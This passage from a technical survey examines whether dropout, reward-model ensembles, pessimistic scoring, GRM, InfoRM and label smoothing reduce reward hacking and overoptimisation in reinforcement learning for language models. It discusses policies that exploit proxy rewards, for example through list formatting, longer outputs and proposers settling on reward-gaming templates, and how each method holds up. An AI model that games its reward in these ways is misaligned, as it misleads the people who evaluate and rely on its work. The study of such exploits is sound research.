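$$\rho = \frac{p(m)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,m)}{p(m)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,m)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,m)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,m)}.$$

Before the first update, the new and old policies are the same, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every action. Any later change in the ratio comes from the weights. The gradient is an unbiased estimate for the policy that generated the data, which is the network with dropout on.

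One could instead average an action's probability over all possible masks, which avoids storing any. There are too many masks to sum over, so one has to estimate the average from a random sample. Hausknecht and Wagener tried this with up to 100 masks per action and found the estimates too noisy for stable learning.

### What replayed masks achieve

On HalfCheetah, replaying the masks made a large difference. The scores below are fractions of what the same algorithm achieved without dropout:

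| Dropout rate | PPO, new masks | PPO, replayed masks | A2C, new masks | A2C, replayed masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.49 |

The PPO comparison is slightly flawed because only the version with replay could keep early stopping. Even so, the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss, and A2C shows the same pattern.

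The small GPT benefited most from replaying dropout masks. When Hausknecht and Wagener trained it with PPO on HalfCheetah and drew new masks for each update, it never did better than chance at any dropout rate. When they replayed the masks, it trained stably at every rate.

Results on three Atari games were less consistent. Replaying the dropout masks raised PPO's relative score on BeamRider from 0.38 to 0.70 at 10% dropout, but lowered it on Breakout from 0.53 to 0.28 at 50% dropout. Hausknecht and Wagener observed that low rates of unmatched dropout often helped PPO in these games, and suspect the noise made the policy try more varied actions. With replayed masks, some policies became overconfident in a few actions.

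Policies without dropout did slightly better on average than policies with it, even after the fix, as one would expect when the training and test environments are the same. Hausknecht and Wagener did not test the policies in other environments, so their experiments show that dropout can be made stable but not that it is useful.

They did check whether dropout should stay on after training. Training with replayed masks optimises the network with dropout on, whereas developers would deploy it with dropout off. Turning dropout off for evaluation nevertheless improved the final HalfCheetah score by 2% for policies trained at 10% dropout, 17% at 25% and 46% at 50%.

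Replaying dropout masks is harder for a large language model. If a model has 32 layers and masks 4,096 activations in each, a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 131 million mask entries, or 16 megabytes at one bit each. Storing the random seed instead takes only a few bytes, but the learning phase must then regenerate exactly the same masks.

Large training runs also tend to use one program to generate text and another to update the weights. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), two widely used programs gave different token probabilities for the same 8-billion-parameter model even without dropout. New numerical routines eliminated the difference. To replay masks in such a pipeline, a developer would have to fix this mismatch and also make both programs apply the same mask to the same activations.

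### Unseen levels in video games

The best evidence that policy dropout can improve generalisation comes from games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) trained agents with PPO on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels, and tested them on new ones. With so few training levels, ordinary agents overfit substantially. According to Hausknecht and Wagener's summary, a dropout rate of 10% improved performance on held-out levels and slightly reduced it on the training levels. The dropout agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents in a parallel test of L2 regularisation.

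Hausknecht and Wagener also inspected the CoinRun code and found that it already replayed the dropout masks in some form, although the CoinRun paper does not mention this. Its positive result therefore provides little evidence about dropout with mismatched masks.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling reached a similar conclusion with a different algorithm in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained agents on the default version of an Atari game for 50 million frames, then tested them on variants of the same game. A 10% dropout rate with L2 regularisation improved performance on the variants but sometimes lowered the score on the default version. Dropout also generally slowed learning. Since the final agents used both regularisers, the gain cannot be attributed to dropout alone. DQN estimates the value of each action rather than its probability, so it has no PPO ratio for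 the masks to distort.

In another CoinRun experiment, dropout instead made generalisation worse. *Network Randomization* (2019) reports that the ordinary agent succeeded in 34.6% of unseen environments, and the agent with dropout in only 25.3%. Slower learning is unlikely to be the reason, because the agents were close to optimal in the environment they had trained on. L2 regularisation made almost no difference, at 34.1%, while a method that randomises how the network processes its visual input reached 76.7%. If the new environments differ mainly in appearance, varying what the agent sees addresses the problem much more directly than deleting activations inside the network.

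Igl and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2019 called selective noise injection. The agent acts without noise while collecting data, and the update combines a gradient computed with noise and one computed without it. The network gets some of the regularising effect without the erratic behaviour that noise can cause during play.

All these experiments used the game's own score as the reward, and the researchers wanted agents to score well. They measured the gap in performance between training and test levels, which can be zero for a policy that boxes its wrong answers. So even a reliable gain on unseen levels would not be evidence that dropout reduces reward hacking.

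### Dropout as a brake on large updates

Dropout with mismatched masks helped a great deal in one case, that of MetaMorph, a transformer that learns to control many robots with different bodies. Its developers attributed much of its performance to positional encoding, which tells the network where each limb comes in a sequence. Xiong, Beck and Whiteson (2023), in *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation*, found that the positional encoding code also applied dropout. When they tested the two separately on flat terrain, the positional encoding made little difference, and most of the improvement came from the dropout.

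This surprised Xiong and colleagues, because the code drew new masks for each update and so distorted PPO's ratios in the way described above. They found that the ratios' distribution stayed stable over repeated updates with dropout and shifted a lot without it. The policy without dropout was probably moving too far on each batch of data. MetaMorph had an early-stopping rule to prevent this, but its threshold of 0.2 was so loose that the rule rarely applied. When they tightened the threshold to 0.03 or 0.05 and removed the dropout, they got similar performance.

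They do not explain how the noise kept the ratios stable. One possibility, based on the clipping table above, is that noise pushes many ratios outside the clipping range, where PPO either gives them no gradient or moves them back towards 1. Whatever the mechanism, dropout helped because it compensated for a badly chosen setting, and the benefit had little to do with redundant features.

In a study of reward hacking, a policy with dropout might keep a higher gold reward after a fixed number of steps simply because it had moved less from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues found with the KL penalty. A fair test would therefore compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, measured with dropout off, as well as at equal numbers of steps.

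### Dropout as a source of exploration

In 2026 several groups brought the idea of dropout back to reinforcement learning for language models, mostly to keep the policy's outputs varied. Only one of their methods drops activations inside the policy.

*Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) applies to an unusual model that reasons by feeding its internal vectors back into itself for six steps, rather than by writing out its reasoning, and then produces an answer. These steps are not random, so repeated attempts at a question follow the same path and, at low sampling temperature, give the same answer. When all the attempts in a GRPO group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and training stalls.

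Jung gives each attempt its own mask, with a dropout rate of 10%, and keeps the mask fixed through all six steps. The 32 attempts at a question therefore differ, and some may be right where others are wrong. The learning phase restores each attempt's random seed to reproduce its mask. Jung proves that if advantages are computed by subtracting the group's mean reward, the expected gradient at the start of each update is 1 − 1/K times the true gradient, where K is the number of attempts in the group. With 32 attempts, the expected gradient is about 97% of the true one.

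Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.29% to 29.01% with dropout, while GRPO without dropout left it unchanged. The gain is small and may be partly due to the choice of training questions, which included GSM-Hard, a set of GSM8K's own test questions with larger numbers. The original model, before its conversion to this style of reasoning, scored 62.47%. The experiment mainly demonstrates that mask replay can work in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Jung states that dropout is used here to add variation, not to regularise. An ordinary language model needs it less because sampling tokens already varies its responses.

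### Dropping words from the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) applies dropout to the possible output tokens. It trains two models from the same starting point, a proposer that writes mathematics problems and a solver that tries to answer them. The proposer earns the most reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, which the method treats as a sign that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard.

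This reward is a flawed proxy, since a solver's answers may also disagree because a problem makes no sense. In practice, the proposer soon settles on a few templates that reliably earn the reward. To prevent this, Dineen and colleagues mask a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary, apart from a few tokens needed for formatting, and draw a new mask for every batch. The mask applies only when the proposer generates text. The update computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, whereas Hausknecht and Wagener recommend using the same mask in both steps.

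Masking 25% of the vocabulary raised the solver's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.8% with 8-billion-parameter models, but lowered it from 38.3% to 36.5% with 4-billion-parameter models. Masking 15% raised the smaller models' average from 38.3% to 39.3%. The proposer's problems became more varied on every measure.

Dineen and colleagues also had another model check the problems from the last round that fell within the rewarded range of difficulty. These counts come closest to measuring whether masking made the proposer's reward harder to exploit:

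| Proposer | Problems in the rewarded range | Well-posed | Correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no mask | 946 | 90% | 29% |
| 4 billion parameters, 25% masked | 1,222 | 76% | 22% |
| 8 billion parameters, no mask | 510 | 91% | 32% |
| 8 billion parameters, 25% masked | 1,408 | 79% | 23% |

At both sizes, a rewarded problem was less likely to be sound when the proposer had trained with the mask. The 8-billion-parameter proposer trained with the mask still produced about twice as many problems with correct answers as the one trained without it (325 against 163), because many more of its problems fell within the range. Vocabulary dropout made the proposer less repetitive and helped the solver, but it did not make the reward a better indicator of problem quality.

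The researchers also trained a single 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, with a checker providing the reward. Without masking, the entropy of its predictions, which measures how varied they are, fell from 0.59 to 0.10. With 5% of the vocabulary masked, the final entropy was 3.8 times higher and accuracy was similar.

### Dropping whole responses

Despite its name, GRPODropout involves no random masks. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, remove selected responses from each group before the update. They start from an estimate of how much one response changes the policy's entropy H:

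$$h_i = \frac{A_i}{G}\,(s_i - H), \qquad s_i = -\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x),$$

where G is the number of responses in the group and A_i is the advantage of response y_i. A response that the policy already finds likely has a low s_i. If it also has a positive advantage, h_i is negative, and reinforcing it makes the policy less varied. Deng and colleagues drop such responses, those with the largest effect first, until the estimated entropy no longer falls. They then shift the remaining advantages to correct the imbalance this creates.

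Across three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score on ten benchmarks was 1.55 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the method kept about seven of every eight responses, and entropy on the training questions ended more than five times higher. Removing the shift in advantages lowered the same model's average score from 65.9 to 16.0.

Such a rule might slow the spread of an exploit that has already become common, because it removes likely responses with high rewards. It would also remove common correct answers, since it cannot distinguish them from exploits. Deng and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics.

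### The missing test against a gold reward

A direct test would train a policy with dropout against a proxy reward and track a gold reward throughout, as Gao and colleagues did for the KL penalty. The result cannot be predicted from theory alone. With replayed masks, the policy maximises the proxy reward averaged over masks. This favours behaviour that still earns the reward when some activations are missing, whether or not that behaviour exploits flaws in the proxy.

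Some exploits might be fragile in this sense, such as an exact string of odd tokens that a reward model overrates, but others are probably robust. Suppose that a correct solution needs 20 activations to all survive dropout, while a neat layout needs only one of two. At 10% dropout, the policy can produce the solution 12% of the time and the layout 99% of the time. Real networks are far more redundant than this, but the example shows how dropout could favour an easy trick over difficult reasoning. If a judge rewards both, training would then push the policy towards the layout more strongly than it would without dropout.

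The nearest experiment with a gold judge applies dropout to the reward rather than the policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a cheap judge marked as met or not met. At every training step, the method ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. It ignored the same criteria for every response to a question, because otherwise the differences between the responses' rewards would partly reflect different criteria. Sharing the selection serves a similar purpose to replaying a dropout mask.

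Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model overoptimised its training reward. On a medical benchmark, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. On scientific questions, the average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Training reward barely changed, so the method did not work merely by stopping the policy from learning.

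Dropping criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were much closer together, at 67.5% and 69.8%, and were almost the same on the medical benchmark. The method is therefore mainly useful to developers who cannot tell when the peak has passed, since those who can run the stronger judge often enough to stop at the peak would gain little from it.

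## Dropout, ensembles and other regularisers in the reward model

Rubric dropout changes the reward, not the policy network. Developers can regularise a learned reward model in a similar way, either during training or when scoring responses. Averaging a reward over random dropout masks should help little in theory, and it failed in an experiment with image generators. Scoring cautiously where several reward models disagree works better, as do some changes to how a single reward model learns. None of these methods corrects a preference for the wrong thing in the labels.

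### Averaging a reward over dropout masks

Dropout in the reward model failed to keep images varied in one experiment with text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The reward is usually a neural network that scores the finished picture, so developers can pass its gradient back into the generator without PPO. After enough of this training, a generator tends to produce almost the same high-scoring image every time. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, tried to prevent this by adding dropout to a network that scored images for beauty, but the images lost their variety even with a dropout rate of 95%.

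Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explained why. Let r_m(x) be the score of image x under mask m. The mask does not depend on the image, so a generator with distribution p maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_m[r_m(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\tilde r(x)], \qquad \tilde r(x) = \mathbb{E}_m[r_m(x)].$$

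The averaged reward r̃ is another deterministic reward. If the objective has no other term, the best generator puts all its probability on the image with the highest r̃. A KL penalty prevents total collapse, but the optimal policy still has the usual formula, with r̃ in place of r.

Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking. They conclude that it follows from maximising an expected reward, whereas Clark and colleagues had blamed deficiencies in the rewards. The proof holds for any reward. Even a perfectly accurate one would lead the generator to produce only the best image for each prompt, so variety would be lost without any error in the reward. The proof therefore does not show whether r̃ has errors as harmful as those of the original.

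Averaging a reward model's score over many dropout masks gives back the original score if the dropout acts just before a linear output layer, because dropout's rescaling keeps each feature's expected value unchanged. If nonlinear layers follow the dropout, the average can differ. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 3 points when ten particular activations are all present. At 50% dropout, all ten survive in only one of every 1,024 masks on average, so the average error falls to 0.003. If any one of the ten is enough to trigger the bonus, the average error is still 2.997. Averaging therefore barely reduces an error that many features can each trigger, and a reward model probably has many ways of detecting something as simple as a box around an answer.

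The argument also concerns averages over masks, while a real update uses one mask at a time. If the criteria in a rubric have equal weight, the average score over random subsets equals the full rubric score, so rubric dropout should not change the optimum, yet it reduced overoptimisation. The argument may not carry over partly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so averaging the advantages over masks does not give the advantage of the average reward. *Rubric Dropout* attributes the benefit to noise in the advantage, which is largest for responses that lead because of a single criterion, but presents this only as an intuition.

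### Scoring pessimistically

Averaging also discards the information in how much the scores vary. Suppose three reward models score two responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 5, 5, 1 | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6 | |
| Mean | 3.67 | 3.50 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 3.4 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.89 | 3.50 | B |

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble avoids response A if it contains an exploit that only the third model scores correctly, but rejects the better response if A is excellent and the third model is wrong. The argument for this pessimism is that optimisation makes overrating a response worse than underrating it, because the policy produces an overrated response more and more often, whereas an underrated one stays rare.

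The minimum and the mean minus half the variance are also fixed functions of the response, so the argument from Jena and colleagues applies to both, and an unconstrained policy would collapse onto whatever maximises them. They can still be better rewards to maximise, so a change can be worthwhile even if it yields "another fixed reward".

Taking the minimum requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. If the third model scored both responses 4 points higher, it would still score B above A by the same margin, but the minimum would be 5 for A and 3.4 for B. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

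Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest of the K scores, at a KL cost with coefficient β. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big).$$

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). At β = 1, the exact formula gives 2.06 for A and 3.50 for B.

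For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, although they note that the two need not match. This is risky with the small penalties in common use. At DeepSeekMath's value of 0.04, the exact formula gives A a score of 1.04, close to the minimum, while the normal approximation gives about −41, far below any individual score. Hahami and colleagues recognise that the approximation is too pessimistic when β is small, but still recommend it as a default because small ensembles cannot support anything more detailed. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five models.

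*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, in a linear setting, a suitable form of pessimism strictly improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling.

### Ensembles with clean and noisy labels

Real preference data contain many inconsistent labels. According to Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. To imitate this, Coste and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 25% of their comparisons. If a response would win with probability P under clean labels, the noisy labels show it winning with probability

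$$0.75P + 0.25(1-P) = 0.25 + 0.5P .$$

When random label flips turn a 95% preference into 73%, the reward gap that fits it falls from 3 points to about 1. Flips at this rate leave the ranking intact if there is enough data, but they shrink every gap by at least half, which makes errors from limited data relatively larger.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxy reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five proxies had the same pretrained weights and data, and differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

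In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score across the ensemble, or penalising variance between its members, prevented overoptimisation in both cases. Taking the mean score still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its final performance considerably. Pessimistic scoring thus let the policy move further while the gold reward held up, which a KL penalty alone could not do in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The pessimistic rules still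 beat a single reward model when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean then has variance

$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big),$$

while the members' disagreement has an expected variance of only s²(1 − ρ). With five members and ρ = 0.8, averaging removes 16% of the error variance, and the disagreement reveals a fifth of it. In the extreme case, where every member gives a boxed answer 2 extra points, those points survive the mean, the minimum and any variance penalty.

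Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on real human preferences, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on familiar data evidently does little to predict which responses a reward model will favour under optimisation.

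Reward models that shared a pretraining run had more errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models on a summarisation task. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences then compared the chosen summaries with those of the supervised model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in their fine-tuning, and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores was generally worse than other ways of combining them, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Hahami and colleagues explain that the minimum discards every score but one, which is a poor choice when the ensemble is small or its members are strongly correlated.

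Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, compared with about 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members of the ensemble gave higher rewards to outputs with these changes.

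The raters had not favoured lists, so the reward models did not learn their preference for lists from a bias in the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same comparisons extrapolate in the same way once the policy's responses are far from the data. Their results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, but probably a better guide to practice, because they used human labels and examined specific exploits. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxy reward models can share their errors, and scores from a language model judge that had not seen the preference data also showed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model's scores did.

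Diversity also matters in ensembles that use fewer computing resources. Some of these share one large network and give each member only its own linear output layer. In an overview of the field, *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that ensembles whose members have separate LoRA updates are more effective against reward hacking than those whose members differ only in the output layer.

### Leaving dropout on while scoring

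Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes much less compute. A developer trains one reward model with dropout, leaves dropout on afterwards, and scores each response several times with different masks. The spread of the scores is an estimate of uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) introduced this method, which researchers now call Monte Carlo dropout.

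*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applied dropout to the last layer of a reward network and compared it with an ensemble as a way to represent uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a version for models trained with DPO, which places dropout just before the output layer and computes the mean and standard deviation of the implied reward over several dropout masks. Only the output layer has to run more than once, so this adds little computation.

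What this spread measures is clearest for a linear output layer that gives each feature h_i a weight w_i. The mean score does not change, but the variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2 ,$$

the same expression that appeared as a penalty in the image classifiers. Take two responses that both score 4, one because of a single feature worth 4 points and the other because of four features worth 1 point each. At 10% dropout, their variances are 1.78 and 0.44. Subtracting a multiple of the variance would therefore favour the response with several independent merits. Averaging over the same masks would leave the two tied.

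This preference is sensible, but it does not detect unfamiliar responses. If a reward model represents tidy layout through many small features, the variance will be low however strange the text becomes. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way as ensembles, because neither method explicitly measures distance from the training data. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that dropout often underestimates a model's uncertainty and that the estimate is sensitive to the dropout rate. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses a different approximation, designed to give more uncertainty further from the training data.

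A rough estimate of variance seems to be enough for some purposes. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout to decide which scores to group as equivalent. Its average result on one reward model stayed between 70.7 and 70.9 with 3, 4, 8 or 12 scoring passes. A variance estimated from four passes has a relative error of about 82% by the formula for ensembles, so the grouping evidently works without a precise variance for each response.

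### Preserving the ability to write text

Instead of combining several scores, developers can change how a single reward model learns. A reward model starts as a language model with a new, random output layer, which is exactly the situation in which Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to limit the distortion by keeping the original text output alongside the new score. Both outputs read the same hidden states, the internal vectors that the network computes for a response. Their generalizable reward model (GRM) minimises

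$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}},$$

where the first term is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second, in the simplest version, rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred response. The hidden states must then remain useful for writing text while they become useful for scoring it.

GRM's text term comes from an argument like the one behind RPO. In the derivation, the reward determines the policy that would exploit it best. GRM relaxes this link by giving the text output its own weights, so the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

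The first test measured how often reward models agreed with recorded preferences. These are the results for a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback:

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment (new) | MT-Bench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
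| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Freezing the pretrained features prevents all distortion but gives the worst accuracy, so the features have to adapt. GRM's largest gain was on one of the new datasets. With ten times as much training data, GRM still raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8%.

On RewardBench, a broader test, GRM's advantage varied with the amount of training data and model size. A 7-billion-parameter GRM with a linear output layer scored 78.3, against 68.2 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same 40,000 comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, the scores were 79.5 and 76.3. With 2-billion-parameter models trained on the larger dataset, GRM scored 70.8 or 71.5, depending on the output layer, and the ensemble scored 71.0.

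Yang, Ding and colleagues then trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model and optimised a policy against them. Best-of-n sampling up to n = 405 with 7-billion-parameter proxies raised the gold reward by 1.5 with GRM and by 0.5 with an ordinary proxy. Under PPO, the gold reward soon fell with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with GRM. When a random 25% of the labels were wrong, the gold reward with GRM still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly.

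These experiments link the two halves of the problem more directly than any test of policy dropout, because the same regulariser made a supervised model more accurate on unfamiliar inputs and made its scores harder to exploit. That makes sense, since a policy under optimisation keeps producing outputs unfamiliar to the reward model. However, the gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so the experiment could not detect errors that training on the whole collection would cause.

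### A noisy bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, restrict how much information about a response can reach the score. Their reward model first compresses the response x into a short random code

$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I),$$

and a small network g computes the reward from s. The network learns both the mean μ(x) and the amount of noise σ(x). For a preferred response x_w and a rejected one x_l, training maximises

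$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \gamma\big[\mathrm{KL}(x_w)+\mathrm{KL}(x_l)\big],$$

where σ(·) in the first term is the logistic function, γ sets the strength of the bottleneck, and KL(x) is the divergence between the distribution of the code for x and a standard normal distribution. For one number in the code, this cost is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big).$$

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise, so it carries no information about the response and incurs no penalty. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.82 nats. The reward model therefore benefits from using a number in the code only if the improvement in predicting preferences outweighs the penalty. This is a form of noise injection in which the network learns where to add the noise.

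In experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward kept rising under InfoRM, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. With an ordinary proxy, the gold reward eventually fell, and it fell further when the labels were noisy. Increasing the KL penalty with the ordinary proxy helped at first, but coefficients above 0.001 constrained the policy so much that the final gold reward was lower.

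Miao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On requests for help, the InfoRM policy won 43% of comparisons with a policy trained against a variance-penalised ensemble and lost 24%, with the rest tied. On summarisation, it won 61% and lost 11%. A policy trained with both InfoRM and the ensemble beat the ensemble-only policy by 49% to 16% on requests for help, so the two approaches seem partly complementary.

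The code can also help detect overoptimisation. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as overoptimised, such as repetitive or excessively cautious ones, tended to have codes far from those of the supervised model's responses. Miao and colleagues turn this into a warning signal by clustering the policy's responses, measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest supervised response, and adding up the distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It could help developers who lack a gold reward decide when to stop training, but it depends on how GPT-4 identifies overoptimisation and may miss an exploit that resembles ordinary responses.

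The bottleneck filters out information that does not help to predict the labels, although Miao and colleagues describe it as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences. If length predicts which response raters chose, encoding it helps to predict the labels and takes little of the bottleneck's capacity, because a single number can represent it.

### Labels that soften during training

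Iterative Data Smoothing changes the labels instead of the network. Zhu and colleagues designed it for the problem in their three-option example, where one unlucky comparison can drive an option's estimated reward towards infinity. Each comparison starts with the label c = 1 for the response that won. After every epoch, the method moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

$$c \leftarrow (1-b)\,c + b\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

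Zhu and colleagues used b = 0.7 in their experiments with language models. If a pair is so rare that the reward model has barely learned from it and still gives even odds, its label falls from 1 to 0.65 after one epoch, 0.55 after two and 0.51 after three. By then the pair has almost no effect on the scores. If the data cover a pair well, the model learns the true odds first, and the labels then settle near them.

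The same rule can correct a flipped label. If the model has learned from other comparisons that a response should win 73% of the time, a mistaken label of 0 rises to 0.51 after one epoch and 0.66 after two. But a large network may memorise the mistake during the first epoch, and the update would then keep the label near 0. Ordinary label smoothing softens all labels equally, regardless of the data. In the comparison by Yang, Ding and colleagues, it improved accuracy on one new dataset and reduced it on the other.

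Zhu and colleagues tested proxy reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons. The ordinary proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss of proxies trained on softened labels kept falling. The gold reward of policies trained against the ordinary proxies declined after a few thousand steps, but it continued to rise for policies trained against the softened-label proxies.

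Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with two options, the only stable outcome is equal rewards and a label of one half, so the method would forget even well-supported preferences if it ran for long enough. Their guarantee covers only a limited training time and a small b. In practice they used a large b and returned to the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss at the end of each epoch, so some of the benefit may come from this form of early stopping.

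### Biases that survive

Later work has kept pessimistic scoring and given it a clearer theory, but does not support the early hope that ensembles would eliminate overoptimisation. *UMM-RM* similarly criticises methods that strengthen a single reward model, which can still inherit systematic biases.

If raters choose a tidy wrong answer over an untidy right one 60% of the time, an ordinary reward model trained on enough such comparisons will score the tidy answer about 0.4 points higher. GRM also learns to generate the tidy answers that raters preferred. InfoRM's training objective favours keeping information about tidiness in the bottleneck, because it helps predict the labels. Iterative Data Smoothing moves the labels towards the raters' 60% preference for the tidy answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the variance of preference data and that bias may also contribute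 to overoptimisation.

Real raters may be wrong in the same direction, and flipping 25% of the labels at random does not test for this kind of error. Random flipping reduces a 60% preference to 55%, for example, but never reverses a preference. Yang, Ding and colleagues list this reliance on synthetic labels as a limitation.

Hahami and colleagues recommend collecting degrees of preference, for example by asking an AI judge how confident it is, because the usual labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. This should make a reward model's uncertainty more accurate. But if the judge confidently prefers tidy answers, the reward model will learn that preference with very little uncertainty, and a pessimistic rule that subtracts uncertainty from the reward will barely lower those answers' scores.

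## Random noise on the weights during reward training

Adding random noise to a policy's weights during reward training favours regions of weights where the reward stays high on average, rather than a single set of weights with a high reward. This should discourage reward hacking only if exploits occupy smaller regions than honest solutions. In one small experiment, a method based on weight noise avoided an exploit that GRPO sometimes found, but differences in how the two methods explore could also explain the result.

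### Averaging the reward over nearby weights

Write J(θ) for the average reward of a policy with weights θ. PPO and GRPO try to raise J at one point, the current weights. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, the objective becomes an average over a neighbourhood:

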